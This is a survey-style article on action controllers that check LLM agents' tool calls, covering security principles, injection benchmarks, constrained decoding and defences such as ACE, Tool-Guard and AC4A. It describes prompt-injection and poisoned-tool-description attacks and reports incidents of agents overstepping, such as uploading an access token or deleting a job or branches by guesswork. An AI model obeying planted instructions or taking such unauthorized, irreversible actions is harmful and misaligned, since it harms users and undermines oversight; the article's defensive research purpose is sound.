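# Action Controllers in LLM Agents: From Plans to Permitted Tool Calls

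## What an action controller is

An action controller is the component of an LLM agent that turns the agent's plan into concrete tool calls and decides whether each one may run. An LLM agent is a program that runs a large language model (LLM) in a loop and connects it to software tools, so that the model's output can send a message, delete a file or pay a bill. A tool call is the model's structured request to run one of those tools, and it contains a function's name and arguments. Most of the principles behind action controllers date from the shared mainframe computers of the early 1970s, where requests came from programs that people had written in advance, whereas an agent's model works out each request as it goes.

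### The agent loop

*AgentArmor* (2025), a paper on defending agents at run time, divides the loop into five steps. The agent first receives the user's request and a system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions and usually a list of tools. The model may then write out its reasoning about what to do next. It then produces a tool call. The tool runs and returns its output. Finally, the agent adds that output to its context and goes back to the reasoning step.

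The context is the text that the model reads before each decision. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) describes a loop in which the context holds the system prompt, the user's request and all earlier tool calls with their results, and the model either calls another tool or returns its final answer on each pass. Some agents also have a separate planner that breaks the goal into steps. According to *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), the loop stops when the agent reaches the goal, uses up its budget or refuses.

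This example is adapted from Zhou and Zhang's survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026). A user asks an office assistant to summarize a set of approved records and email the summary to Alice, the contact at a partner company. The assistant calls a tool that fetches the records and adds their text to its context. It drafts the summary, looks up Alice's address in a company directory, and proposes a call to the mail tool with a recipient, a subject and a body. But one of the fetched documents contains an instruction to copy Bob. If the model follows that instruction, the proposed call has two recipients. The call looks normal because the mail tool accepts several addresses and the assistant has permission to send mail.

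### Two jobs and many names

The controller does two jobs, which fail in different ways. One is forming the call. The model's output is only text until software parses it. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a widely used security test for agents, notes that many model developers offer function-calling interfaces, in which an application passes descriptions of its tools to the model and the model returns function calls. The agent still has to determine which function fits the step, where each argument comes from, and whether the arguments match the tool's schema, the formal description of what the tool accepts.

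The other job is the permission check, which allows a proposed call, blocks it, or refers it to a person or a further check. The message to Alice and Bob is well formed but fails this check, while a message to Alice with a misspelt address passes it but is useless. In the terms of classical security, Dehghantanha calls the model an "untrusted code generator" whose output the system has to validate before executing anything.

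"Action controller" is only one name for this component. *StepGuard* (2026) places a "guard model" in front of tool execution, and other papers and products use the terms gateway, guardrail, policy engine or permission checker. Often no single program fills this role. Zhou and Zhang found systems that check the tool call itself, systems that intercept a browser's network requests, and systems that confine the processes serving tools over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to external tools.

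Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, divides action control among several components. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes fixed rules that allow harmless calls such as file reads, a language model that judges riskier calls, and a probe that scans tool results for planted instructions. A sandbox, which isolates the tools from the rest of the machine, is a separate option. Willison (2026) reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that auto mode would become the default for new sessions on most plans from 14 August 2026.

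### Principles from computer security

Anderson (1972) wrote *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The threat was a malicious user who already had legitimate access and could run any program on the machine. Anderson's solution was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The list can be pictured as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing they might reach, and the permitted operations in the cells.

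Such a mechanism must be tamper-proof, run on every reference, and be small enough to analyze and test completely. Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers. Most of that system ran in a state that suspended the memory checks, and at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to test completely.

Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which describes protection as a wall around each object, with a guarded door. Two of the principles recur throughout the literature on agents. Least privilege means that every program and user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Complete mediation means that the system checks that every access to every object is authorized. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that a system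 that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check must update it whenever the authority changes. Fail-safe defaults, which also bears on agents, means listing what is permitted rather than what is prohibited. A mistake in a list of permissions tends to block something legitimate, and somebody soon complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through and may go unnoticed.

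The grant is the part of the user's authority handed over for the task, along with its conditions. In this example, it lets the assistant read the approved records and send the summary to Alice. The authorization scope is the set of objects and operations the grant covers, which includes Alice's address but not Bob's. The policy is the set of rules that determine which tool calls are allowed and when. Under least privilege, the assistant would have only the permissions in the grant. Under complete mediation, every outgoing message would go through the check, including one sent by a script the assistant wrote itself.

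Security engineers also separate the decision point from the enforcement point. The decision point checks a request against the policy and returns an answer. The request must then pass through the enforcement point, which applies that answer. Zhou and Zhang describe how a restriction can be lost between the two. The policy correctly allows the summary to go only to Alice, but the system then issues a credential that grants general permission to send mail. The credential is valid and doesn't include the restriction, so the mail service has no basis for blocking a message to Bob.

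OWASP, a non-profit organization that publishes lists of common software risks, uses the term "excessive agency" for agents that have more power than their task requires. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines it as the weakness that enables damaging actions when a model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated, whatever the cause. It attributes the weakness to excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy, and illustrates all three with an assistant that summarizes incoming mail. The developer chose a plug-in that can also send mail, and a malicious message leads the assistant to forward private information to an attacker. A plug-in that only reads mail would remove the excessive functionality, a read-only credential would remove the excessive permissions, and requiring the user to press "send" would remove the excessive autonomy.

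OWASP also advises developers to put authorization in the systems that receive the calls and not to rely on a language model to decide what is allowed. Anderson's third requirement supports this advice, because nobody can test a large neural network completely. But a fixed rule cannot determine whether "clean up old branches" covers branches on a shared server, because that depends on what the user meant. Designers who want a controller to interpret intent must therefore use a component they cannot fully verify, and most of the disagreement over how to build controllers is about this tradeoff.

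### Why agents strain these principles

Zhou and Zhang observe that in a conventional distributed system, programmers fix the possible sequence of calls in code and keep that control logic apart from untrusted data. An agent composes its sequence at run time from text that mixes instructions with outside observations, so the user's request and the line about Bob reach the model through the same channel. Debenedetti and colleagues write that LLMs operate directly on text and lack a formal way to tell instructions from data.

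Least privilege is harder to apply when the privileges a task needs depend on how the agent does it. Suppose the assistant could either summarize the records on the company's own machine or pull a broader dataset and send it to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need every permission for the outside service, so a check based on that plan would approve them all, even though the task never required them. Zhou and Zhang therefore want the agent to consider permissions while it is still choosing a plan. They propose that it look for a plan π that would do the job well enough and whose required permissions, A(π), are all among those available under the current grant, G (A(π) ⊆ G). If it finds none, it can ask for a wider grant or offer a reduced result. But the agent often cannot compare plans until it has looked around, so the first grant has to leave room for exploration.

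Complete mediation is difficult because one call can have many effects. A request to an outside service may trigger further actions there that checks inside the agent can't detect. Effects can also be delayed. For example, a user may withdraw approval for a message while it is still in a queue. Effects can also influence the agent's later actions. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) traces how a hostile input alters the model's reasoning, the resulting decision changes a memory or an outside system, and the agent later reads that changed state and acts on it again.

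The agent needs much of what it reads, so a controller cannot solve the problem by ignoring all of it. The assistant, for example, needs the directory to find Alice. Zhou and Zhang distinguish evidence from authority. The directory supplies a fact that settles a choice the user has already permitted, while following the line in the document would cause a disclosure the user never permitted. Both are relevant and both change the arguments of the same call, so the controller can treat them differently only if it tracks where each piece of text came from and which decisions its source may influence.

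### Why an agent proposes a bad call

Anthropic's account of auto mode lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The first is overeager behaviour, in which the agent understands the user's goal and tries to serve it but goes beyond what the user authorized. Anthropic's internal incident log includes an agent that uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster and another that tried to alter the structure of a live database. The second is an honest mistake, in which the agent misjudges what its action will affect, for instance by taking a shared resource for a test copy. The third is prompt injection. In its indirect form, an attacker redirects the agent from the user's task by planting instructions in content the agent reads. The fourth is a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own. When it described auto mode, Anthropic said it did not see this in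 practice, though it tests each model for it.

All four causes could put the wrong recipient on the assistant's message. An overeager assistant might copy Alice's manager because that seemed helpful, and a mistaken one might pick another Alice from the directory. The planted line produces the copy to Bob. A misaligned model might send the summary somewhere for reasons unrelated to the request. Anthropic concludes that the defence in every case is to block the action, and a check on the call itself has the advantage of applying to all four. A filter that looks only for planted instructions would miss the other three, which involve none. The cause still matters when interpreting test results, because an attacker can keep rewording an injection until something gets past the check, while an honest mistake does not adapt.

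### Measuring a controller

Two rates describe a permission check. The miss rate, which many papers call the false-negative rate, is the share of unauthorized actions that the check lets through. The false-block rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of authorized actions that it stops. Neither means much without the other, since a check that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero.

The proportion of unauthorized calls also matters. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 authorized calls and 10 unauthorized ones, and its check has a false-block rate of 1 per cent and a miss rate of 20 per cent. The check blocks 100 authorized calls and 8 unauthorized ones, and lets 2 unauthorized calls through. When unauthorized calls are this rare, even a low false-block rate can account for nearly all the interruptions a user sees.

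Studies of prompt injection usually report the attack success rate instead, the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. This rate measures the whole agent, not just the check. If the model follows the line about Bob in 10 out of 100 attempts and the check lets half of those calls run, the attack success rate is 5 per cent while the miss rate is 50 per cent. An agent with a poor check may therefore still have a low attack success rate if its model seldom falls for the attack.

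Blocking bad calls also does not guarantee a good outcome. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) favour a measure called the safe success rate, the share of all tasks that the agent completes correctly without breaking a safety rule. They cite a study of agents handling customer transactions in which the controls blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions. In most settings, however, the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is one study in a narrow domain, and Dantas and colleagues call for replication, but it is a good reason to measure completed tasks as well as blocked calls.

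### AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench

Many of the published figures come from two tests. One of them, AgentDojo, gives an agent ordinary tasks in a simulated office workspace, Slack account, travel agency or bank, where some of the data it reads contains an attacker's instructions. The first version had 97 user tasks and 629 security cases, each pairing a user task with an attacker's goal. According to *SecOPD* (2026), version 1.2.1 has 949 such pairs, 560 of them in the office workspace.

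Ordinary program code then checks the simulated accounts to see what changed. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge. AgentDojo reports benign utility (the share of user tasks solved with no attack present), utility under attack, and the attack success rate. For utility under attack, the original paper counts a run only if the agent solves the user's task without adversarial side effects, whereas *SecOPD* describes the measure as success on the user's task under injection and notes that the metrics can overlap. Under the second definition, a run that mails the summary to Alice and copies Bob could count as a success for both the user and the attacker.

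*Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) covers more attack routes: the system prompt, the user's prompt, tool results and the agent's memory. It has 10 scenarios, including finance and autonomous driving, with one agent for each and more than 400 tools. An attack succeeds if the agent uses the attacker's chosen tools. The highest average attack success rate in the paper is 84.30 per cent, but it was measured on 2024 models and is weak evidence about current ones.

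Both tests have known limits. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) criticizes current benchmarks for using mostly static tasks, template-based attacks and coarse pass-or-fail scoring, which together can give a false sense of security. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found that fixed attack sets often overstate how well a defence works, and that agents are most exposed when the user's request is vague. Across a wider set of studies and benchmarks, Baek and colleagues found that most of the evidence comes from single-agent settings, with much less on long-running tasks or several agents working together.

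Neither test's attack success rate counts overeager actions or honest mistakes, because success is defined by an attacker's goal. Anthropic had to gather its 52 overeager cases from real sessions in which an employee had refused an action or someone had flagged it afterwards.

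## From a plan to concrete tool calls

A request such as "summarize the approved records and email the summary to Alice" doesn't specify which functions to call or Alice's email address. The agent has to turn the request into calls that software can execute, and each stage of that conversion can go wrong.

### From the request to the call

The agent starts with the goal, in this case emailing Alice a summary. It breaks the goal into subtasks: fetch the records, write the summary, find Alice's address, and send the message. For each subtask, it picks an available tool and fills in the arguments. Some arguments come from the request and some from earlier tool results. The model makes up others, such as the subject line.

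The target of a call, meaning the person, file or account it acts on, needs separate treatment from the other arguments. Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, write an action as a = ⟨t, B, x⟩, where t is the tool, B is the set of targets the agent has chosen for the names in the request, and x is everything else. If the request names only "Alice", the mail tool still needs an address, so the agent must decide which Alice the user means.

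The model then writes the call as structured text, usually in JSON, a format made of named fields and values. The agent program parses the text and checks it against the tool's schema. If a required field is missing or a value has the wrong type, the program rejects the call. Only valid calls go on to the permission check, which needs a well-formed call to evaluate.

*ToolScan*, a study summarized in *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), sorts models' tool-calling errors into seven types: too few calls, repeated calls, invented function names, wrong argument names, wrong argument types, wrong argument values and badly formatted output. A parser with a schema can catch all of these except missing calls, repeated calls and wrong values, because in those cases every call it receives is well formed.

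### Schemas and constrained decoding

A developer can put the schema in the prompt and rely on the model to follow it, or enforce the schema as the model writes, which is called constrained decoding. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2026) describes the general algorithm. A checking program tests whether each candidate token tⱼ would be a valid continuation of the text so far, s₁ … sᵢ. For example, if the schema requires a number, an opening quotation mark fails the test. The program returns a mask of ones and zeros, and the decoder sets the probability of every failing token to zero before it chooses the next one.

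Their own version handles calls to web services. Once the model has written the type of request, the constraints narrow the choice to addresses that accept that type, then to the parameters of the chosen address, then to values of the right type. The model cannot close the list of parameters until it has supplied all the required ones. On 395 tasks for Asana, Google Calendar, Google Sheets and Slack, open models without help got an average of 13 per cent of complete calls right. Constraints eliminated illegal addresses, request types and arguments. They also raised correctness by an average of 209 per cent, but from such a low base that many calls were still wrong. Adding documentation to the prompt had mixed effects. When the task already supplied the correct address, correctness fell by 3 per cent, because the models filled in parameters that the task did not need.

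*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) examines which errors remain when decoding is constrained. Across five small models and 14 tasks, constraints raised the share of valid outputs to 100 per cent for every model, from a range of 78.6 to 100 per cent. They eliminated one common fault, prices written as text instead of numbers. But one task required two calls, a web search and an email, and the smallest model wrote only the search, with or without constraints. This output was valid because the schema required only one call. Another model wrote both calls and received full marks, although the body of its email was an empty numbered list. Larger models make fewer such mistakes, but a schema cannot rule them out because it specifies only the form of a call.

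OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer constrained decoding. According to *ExtractBench* (2026), each accepts only part of the JSON Schema standard, and accuracy can fall when a schema is large or deeply nested. A tighter schema can still help a controller. If the recipient field accepts only addresses from a list of partner contacts, the model cannot invent an address, though it can still choose Bob's if Bob is on the list.

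### The right tool on the wrong target

Suresh Babu and Indukuri wrote 60 office tasks to study target selection on its own. The right tool was always available, but the target was often unclear. They tested five models with six methods each, and the models never picked the wrong tool in 1,800 runs. Agents that had to act at once still acted on the wrong person, document or event in 24 to 26 per cent of runs. Calendar requests that depended on dates had some of the highest error rates, and the simplest agents chose the wrong event every time. Part of the overall error rate comes from the study's design, because any action counted as an error in truly ambiguous tasks and these agents could not ask for clarification.

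Two of the six methods placed a gate in front of the call. For a name m in the request, the gate collects the possible matches and gives each candidate e a score s(m, e) between 0 and 1. It accepts the best candidate, ê, only if

s(m, ê) > τ and s(m, ê) − s(m, e₂) > δ,

where e₂ is the runner-up, τ is the minimum confidence and δ is the minimum lead. If two people called Alice score 0.80 and 0.78 and δ is 0.1, the agent has to ask. In the experiment itself, prompts that told the model to compare candidates stood in for calibrated scores.

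The gate eliminated wrong targets, but task success fell from 74 to 31.7 per cent, and to 26 per cent in a stricter version that also had to record evidence for each choice. The basic gate deferred in the other 68.3 per cent of runs, although only about 8 per cent of runs involved a truly ambiguous request. The reported rate of unnecessary questions was zero because it covered only tasks with a single plausible target, which left out the many tasks the agent could have settled by checking dates or owners.

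Two examples that Anthropic adapted from its incident log involve the same kind of guess. In one, a user told the agent to "cancel my job". The agent queried a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The agent chose the right tool and the job existed, so the call would have passed a schema check. But "my" limits the request to the user's own jobs, and a similar name is not evidence that the job belonged to the user.

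Another user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", separate lines of work in a code repository. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a delete command. The request did not define "old", and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Anthropic designed auto mode to block both the earlier call, because the job might belong to someone else, and this one, because the request was too vague to justify an irreversible deletion. Auto mode treats whatever the agent chooses for itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. In both cases the agent could have safely listed the candidates and let the user pick.

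*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tests this kind of vagueness on 69 families of infrastructure tasks. It varies how clearly the request states the intent, how clearly it identifies the target, and how much damage a mistake could do, while keeping the correct safe action the same. Across several configurations of the coding agents OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex, unclear targets were the main source of wrong-target actions. Cues about possible damage had only a weak effect, so developers cannot rely on these agents to be more careful when a mistake could do more damage.

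### Planning step by step or in advance

An agent can make these choices one at a time or settle most of them before it begins. ReAct, a pattern Yao and colleagues presented in 2023 that became standard for early agents, repeats a loop of reasoning, tool call and result, so each choice can draw on everything the agent has learnt so far. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) argues that this loop makes web agents insecure by design, because the model reads untrusted content immediately before choosing its next action. It also argues that the repeated reasoning adds cost and delay, and that an early mistake changes what the agent sees in later rounds.

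A plan-then-execute agent writes the whole plan before acting. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes a version in which a planner, usually a strong model, turns the request into a list of steps or a graph where some steps wait for others. An executor, which can be a smaller model or ordinary code, then carries out the steps. A verifier may inspect the plan before anything runs. The paper also recommends giving the executor only the tools for its current step, so that it cannot send mail while fetching records.

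Under a fixed plan, the line about Bob arrives too late to add a step, but it can still corrupt the data passed between steps. It may end up in the summary, and it may change the recipient if the plan takes the address from a fetched document. Systems such as CaMeL track where each value came from to guard against this. The original weakness also returns if the executor is itself a ReAct agent, because it can be misled within a step.

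Fixed plans are also less flexible. An agent told to "do what Alice's email asks" can't make a complete plan until it reads the email. *ActGuard* (2026) argues that restricting tools too early may block operations that the task needs later. It raises this objection to several earlier defences tested on AgentDyn, a benchmark in which agents must adapt to what they find. An agent can replan after a failure, but if the planner reads the failed tool's output first, untrusted text can again influence its decisions.

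It is unclear how many real tasks need this freedom. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) cites earlier work showing that plan-then-execute supports every task in WebArena, a benchmark for web agents. This means that a suitable plan can exist for each task, but an agent may not reliably produce one. The paper also describes newer designs that write branching plans in advance, or that keep step-by-step execution but mask and quarantine untrusted content.

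### Abstract-Concrete-Execute

A planner normally reads descriptions of the installed tools written by the tools' developers. *ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, NDSS security symposium, February 2026) demonstrates attacks on IsolateGPT, an earlier system that runs each app in isolation. IsolateGPT's planner trusted app descriptions, so a malicious description could get a rival app dropped from the plan. A second language model read the apps' raw output, so a malicious result could halt the run or falsify another app's answer.

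Their alternative, Abstract-Concrete-Execute (ACE), has three phases. In the first, the abstract planner sees only the user's request and, where necessary, a trusted description of the setting. It does not know which apps the user has installed. It invents "abstract apps", which have a name, a description and typed inputs and outputs but no working code, and then writes a short program that calls them. For the running example, the program might be:

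```
records = RecordReader(folder="approved")
summary = TextSummarizer(text=records)
address = ContactFinder(name="Alice")
EmailSender(to=address, body=summary)
```

The real planning language is a restricted form of Python with type declarations. It allows if-statements and simple loops, but not file access, mutable lists or code that runs other code. These restrictions make programs easier to analyse.

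The second phase maps each abstract app to an installed one. A similarity filter discards apps whose descriptions are irrelevant. A language model then judges each remaining pair of abstract and installed apps separately, so one app's description cannot cause the model to reject another app. Where the inputs or outputs differ, the model also supplies a translation between them.

Before the program runs, ACE checks where information could flow. Each app has a clearance, and the user labels the request by sensitivity. In a simple scheme, a label is a set of categories such as medical, financial and personal, and data may flow to any app whose clearance includes all of the data's categories. If ⊑ means "may flow into" and ⊔ combines labels, a call to app f with inputs x₁ … xₙ must satisfy

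label(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(xₙ) ⊑ label(f).

In ACE, an app's output takes the app's own label, because the app may have used any data it had clearance to see. If one step loads bank details labelled financial and the next passes them to a mail app cleared only for personal data, ACE rejects the plan because {financial} is not a subset of {personal}.

A program can also leak information without copying it. For example, setting a variable to 0 or 1 depending on the first character of a secret reveals part of the secret. ACE therefore treats a branch's condition as an input to every statement in the branch. In a loop, labels can accumulate from one pass to the next, so ACE repeats the analysis until they stop changing. If no combination of installed apps satisfies the rules, ACE stops with an error.

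In the third phase, the program runs in a container that cannot call apps directly. It sends each request to a trusted orchestrator, which checks the types and starts the app in its own container with only the privileges it needs. The result goes into a typed variable, and no language model reads it to decide what to do next. When a malicious taxi app returned instructions instead of a fare, ACE reported a type error for that app and still showed the user the correct fare from the other taxi app.

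ACE blocked all three attacks that had worked on IsolateGPT. On InjecAgent, a benchmark with 1,054 injection cases, it never ran an attacker's app. On Agent Security Bench, it ran one in 3 of 2,000 trials, and each time the app suited the user's request. These scores follow largely from the design, since the injected text arrives after ACE has fixed the plan and the measure counts only whether the attacker's app ran.

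Usefulness varied much more. On InjecAgent, ACE called the expected app in 83.6 per cent of cases with GPT-4o but in only 60.7 per cent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mostly because it failed to match an abstract app to the right installed one. Neither benchmark checks whether the final answer is correct. Li and colleagues used a tool-use test from LangChain, a company that makes agent software, for that purpose. With GPT-4.1, ACE achieved the following averages:

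| Task | Correct final result | Cost per request | Time per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type a word using one tool | 95.0% | $0.01 | 11.73 s |
| Type a word using 26 tools | 80.0% | $0.27 | 20.95 s |
| Answer questions from a database | 85.7% | $0.10 | 14.74 s |

The 26-tool task takes the longest because the number of pairs to judge can grow with the number of abstract apps multiplied by the number of installed apps. On that task, a combination of GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini took 48 seconds and was no more accurate. The IsolateGPT paper had reported 39.21 seconds for the one-tool task, so ACE's extra planning did not make it slower than IsolateGPT, which it was meant to replace.

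Li and colleagues do not formally guarantee that the flow check catches every leak, because Python's behaviour is too complex to analyse fully. ACE also handles only single requests, not continuing conversations. The running example has a further gap, because clearances apply to apps, not to the people who receive messages. If a malicious directory app returned Bob's address in answer to a search for Alice, the address would have the right type and the plan would send the summary to Bob.

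### Poisoned tool descriptions

ACE hides tool descriptions from the planner, but most agents use them to choose tools. In *Think Twice Before You Act*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied attacks in which a minor tool's description leads the model to make an unwanted call to a more sensitive tool. The poisoned tool never has to run, because its description stays in the planner's context at every step. They altered about 40 per cent of the tools in AgentDojo and tested five existing defences, including two that enforce explicit rules on tool use, but attack success remained relatively high. These results show that it is unsafe to treat tool descriptions as trusted text, as developers usually have.

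Their repair, Tool-Guard, relies on isolated planning, which divides the tools into two lists. One is called "Influenced" and starts empty, and the other holds all the remaining tools. At each step, Tool-Guard prompts the planner twice for a next action, each time with the tool descriptions from only one list. The planner can return that no tool in the list is suitable. Tool-Guard then picks one of the proposed calls and uses a language model to check whether the call fits the user's request and the progress so far, and whether its arguments come from the request or from earlier tool results. Neither check uses the tool descriptions.

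If a call fails, Tool-Guard moves the tool the call would have used to the "Influenced" list and plans again. That tool is often harmless, such as an ordinary mail tool that another tool's poisoned description has drawn into the plan. The planner then considers the mail tool without seeing that description, so the agent can still send legitimate mail.

In five repeated runs on AgentDojo, average attack success under Tool-Guard ranged from 0.40 to 1.54 per cent across three models. Without a defence, the basic attack succeeded in 10.31 per cent of cases on GPT-4o-mini. An automated search for more effective wording raised that figure to 15.45 per cent. With Tool-Guard, the search raised attack success to only 2.06 per cent. Tool-Guard used about 1.5 times as many tokens and took about 3.7 times as long as an undefended agent.

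Shi and colleagues also removed the separate lists and kept only the checks. Attack success on GPT-4o stayed at 2.06 per cent, but the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack fell from 72.16 to 55.67 per cent. The checks therefore provide most of the security, while isolated planning lets the agent continue after a rejection. The second check accepts arguments from earlier tool results. An address planted in a result could therefore pass it, so an agent with Tool-Guard still needs a defence against indirect prompt injection.

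### Choosing a plan that fits the grant

The choice of plan also decides whether the agent can stay within its grant, the condition that Zhou and Zhang write as A(π) ⊆ G. In the running example, suppose the grant is

G = {read approved records, run local programs, look up Alice, send the summary to Alice}.

The local plan summarizes the approved records on the company's own machine. It needs exactly these four permissions, so it fits the grant. The hosted plan, which uses the outside analysis service, needs a different set:

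A(π_hosted) = {read the broader dataset, upload it to the service, look up Alice, send the summary to Alice}.

The first two permissions lie outside G. Existing systems handle permissions at different stages. Zhou and Zhang contrast MiniScope, which selects permissions for an existing plan, with Prudentia, which uses policies and data labels to guide planning.

A ReAct agent has no complete plan to compare with the grant in advance, so it needs either a broad grant at the start or a decision on each call as it arises. A plan-then-execute agent can make this comparison before it acts, although a branching plan needs the permissions for every branch even if the agent follows only one. ACE can make the comparison only in the second phase, because `TextSummarizer` could map to a local program or to the hosted service, and the abstract plan would look the same in both cases. The flow check would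 reject the hosted service if the service's clearance did not cover the records.

Some plans are hard to rank. One may need access to sensitive local files, while another sends less sensitive data to an outside company. Zhou and Zhang suggest presenting such plans together with the access each requires. They also propose authorizing limited exploration first. In the running example, the user could let the assistant see a list of record titles, then decide whether to grant access to their contents after it proposes a plan.

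## Working out what a tool call will do

The mail tool in the running example takes a recipient, a subject and a body. A permission check can read all three, but the user's grant specifies who may receive which information, and the arguments may not show who will receive what. For example, the recipient could be a mailing list that includes Bob. Before a controller can apply a policy, it has to work out which resources a call will access and what it will change.

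A controller usually works out what a tool call will do in three steps. It reduces equivalent calls to one standard form, finds the objects that the names in the call refer to, and determines which permissions the operation needs on those objects.

### One form for equivalent calls

Models write the same action in many ways. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026), a design for an action controller, gives three versions of one deployment: the sentence "Deploy the payments service to production," a call with the values `deploy`, `payments` and `prod`, and a call with `release`, `payments` and `production`. A rule that looks for `deploy` and `prod` would catch only the second.

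Faramesh therefore converts every proposal to a standard form before it applies any rule, a process called canonicalization. It parses the proposal into a structured action and discards the model's explanation. It then fills in default values, replaces synonyms with terms from a fixed vocabulary and puts the fields in a fixed order. The result lists the actor, the target system, the operation, the resource, the parameters, the context and the "blast radius", a label for how much the action could affect. If two proposals I₁ and I₂ would have the same effects, canonicalization must give

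Canon(I₁) = Canon(I₂) = A.

Faramesh returns permit, defer or deny based only on the policy, A and the current state of the system, such as the remaining budget. It attaches this decision to a hash of A, a short fingerprint that changes if A changes. A tool should run only when it receives a signed permit with the matching fingerprint.

On one Apple M1 computer, Fatmi reduced 10,000 variants of an action to a single fingerprint. A complete decision took a median of 2.24 milliseconds. The test program generated the variants in controlled ways, so the result shows that the software is consistent, but not that it would recognize every equivalent call a model might write.

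Someone still has to decide which differences between calls matter. One of Fatmi's examples treats two emails as the same although the body of one ends with an extra space. This is harmless in an email, but a space can matter in a password or a file name. A rule may fail to catch a reworded call if canonicalization doesn't recognize it as equivalent. Merging two different actions also extends permission for one to the other. Fatmi leaves hidden side effects of tools out of scope and notes that canonicalization cannot resolve a vague request.

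### From names to objects

A call in standard form still contains names. In *Names Are Not Objects*, Commey (2026) argues that many exploits against coding agents happen because a check approves a name and a later step connects that name to a different object. For example, a file path may be a symbolic link, which points to another file. Six coding assistants followed such a link in a project and wrote to a file in the user's home directory. Their approval dialogs showed the link's name, so users could not see which file would change.

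Commey's system, Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC), follows links as the operating system would, confirms that the resulting path lies inside the project folder, and then compares that path with the rules. If `config.txt` is a link to a file of passwords, the reviewer sees a request to read the password file. A file can also have several equally valid names, known as hard links. ZTAC cannot tell what the other names are, so it asks for approval before reading such a file.

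Commey ran 74 scripted attacks against several designs. An allowlist of tools and commands let 66 succeed, and adding a sandbox around commands reduced this to 56. ZTAC let 2 succeed and held 14 for a reviewer. Both successful attacks hid a secret in traffic to an address the policy allowed. Name resolution accounts for only part of this improvement, because ZTAC also confines the agent itself and includes a human approval step. Removing only the approval step let 18 more attacks through. ZTAC completed 43 of 46 ordinary operations but only 4 of 7 longer workflows.

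### AC4A: from operations to permissions

Once the controller has identified the objects, it must determine what the operation does to them. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) leaves this to the application, whose developers know what each function does. AC4A is an access control framework for both agents that call an application's programming interface (API) and agents that operate its web pages.

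Each application describes its resources as a tree of types. A calendar might use `Year::Month::Day`, where a year includes all its months and a month all its days. Filling in values selects a set of resources, so `Year(2026)::Month(June)` means every event in June 2026. A question mark stands for any value. The application also defines its actions, typically read, write and create. A permission pairs a set of resources with an action:

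(`Year(2026)::Month(June)`, read).

AC4A does not interpret the values, so a user could grant access to a month called "Marchuary". This would be harmless because no real call would need it.

The application also supplies a permission function, which takes the name of an API function and the actual arguments of a call, and returns a set of permissions sufficient for that call. For a request to list events from 1 to 31 January 2024, it returns read permission for that month. The permissions it returns may be broader than the call needs. For events from 1 January to 15 February, it could return read permission for 46 separate days or for two whole months. Returning the broader permission is safe but may block a call that the user's grant covers.

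AC4A then compares the permissions the call needs with those the user has granted. It does so with another function from the application:

resource_difference(Need, Have) ⇒ Remaining.

For each action, AC4A starts with everything the call needs and subtracts what each granted permission covers. It allows the call only if nothing remains for any action. Suppose the mail application defines a `Recipient` resource type. A message to Alice and Bob needs create permission for `Recipient(Alice)` and `Recipient(Bob)`. If the granted permissions cover only the first, `Recipient(Bob)` remains and AC4A blocks the call. Its dashboard shows the user what remains so they can decide whether to grant it.

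The difference function can be imprecise as long as it errs towards blocking. Sharma and Grossman call it sound if it never returns resources outside the original need, but this condition is too weak. A function that always returned an empty set would satisfy it and approve every call. The function must also keep every needed resource that the granted permission does not cover.

For web pages, a configuration file links parts of the page to resources and actions. AC4A places a dark box over any part the agent lacks permission for before the agent sees the page. The file can also specify how to read a value from the page, such as the month shown on a calendar. Parts of a page that match no entry stay visible, so a missing entry exposes information, contrary to Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. For API calls with no mapping, Sharma and Grossman suggest requiring broad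 permissions, so that an omission usually blocks the call.

AC4A treats the agent and its model as untrusted. It trusts its own code, the permissions it receives and the applications' mappings, and it cannot independently check the mappings. If a calendar's permission function reports that a call reads January when it also reads half of February, AC4A will enforce the wrong limit. Such errors are easy to make. The paper's sample calendar function infers the action from words in the API function's name, such as "create" or "update", and treats everything else as a read. A function called `delete_event` would therefore need only read permission.

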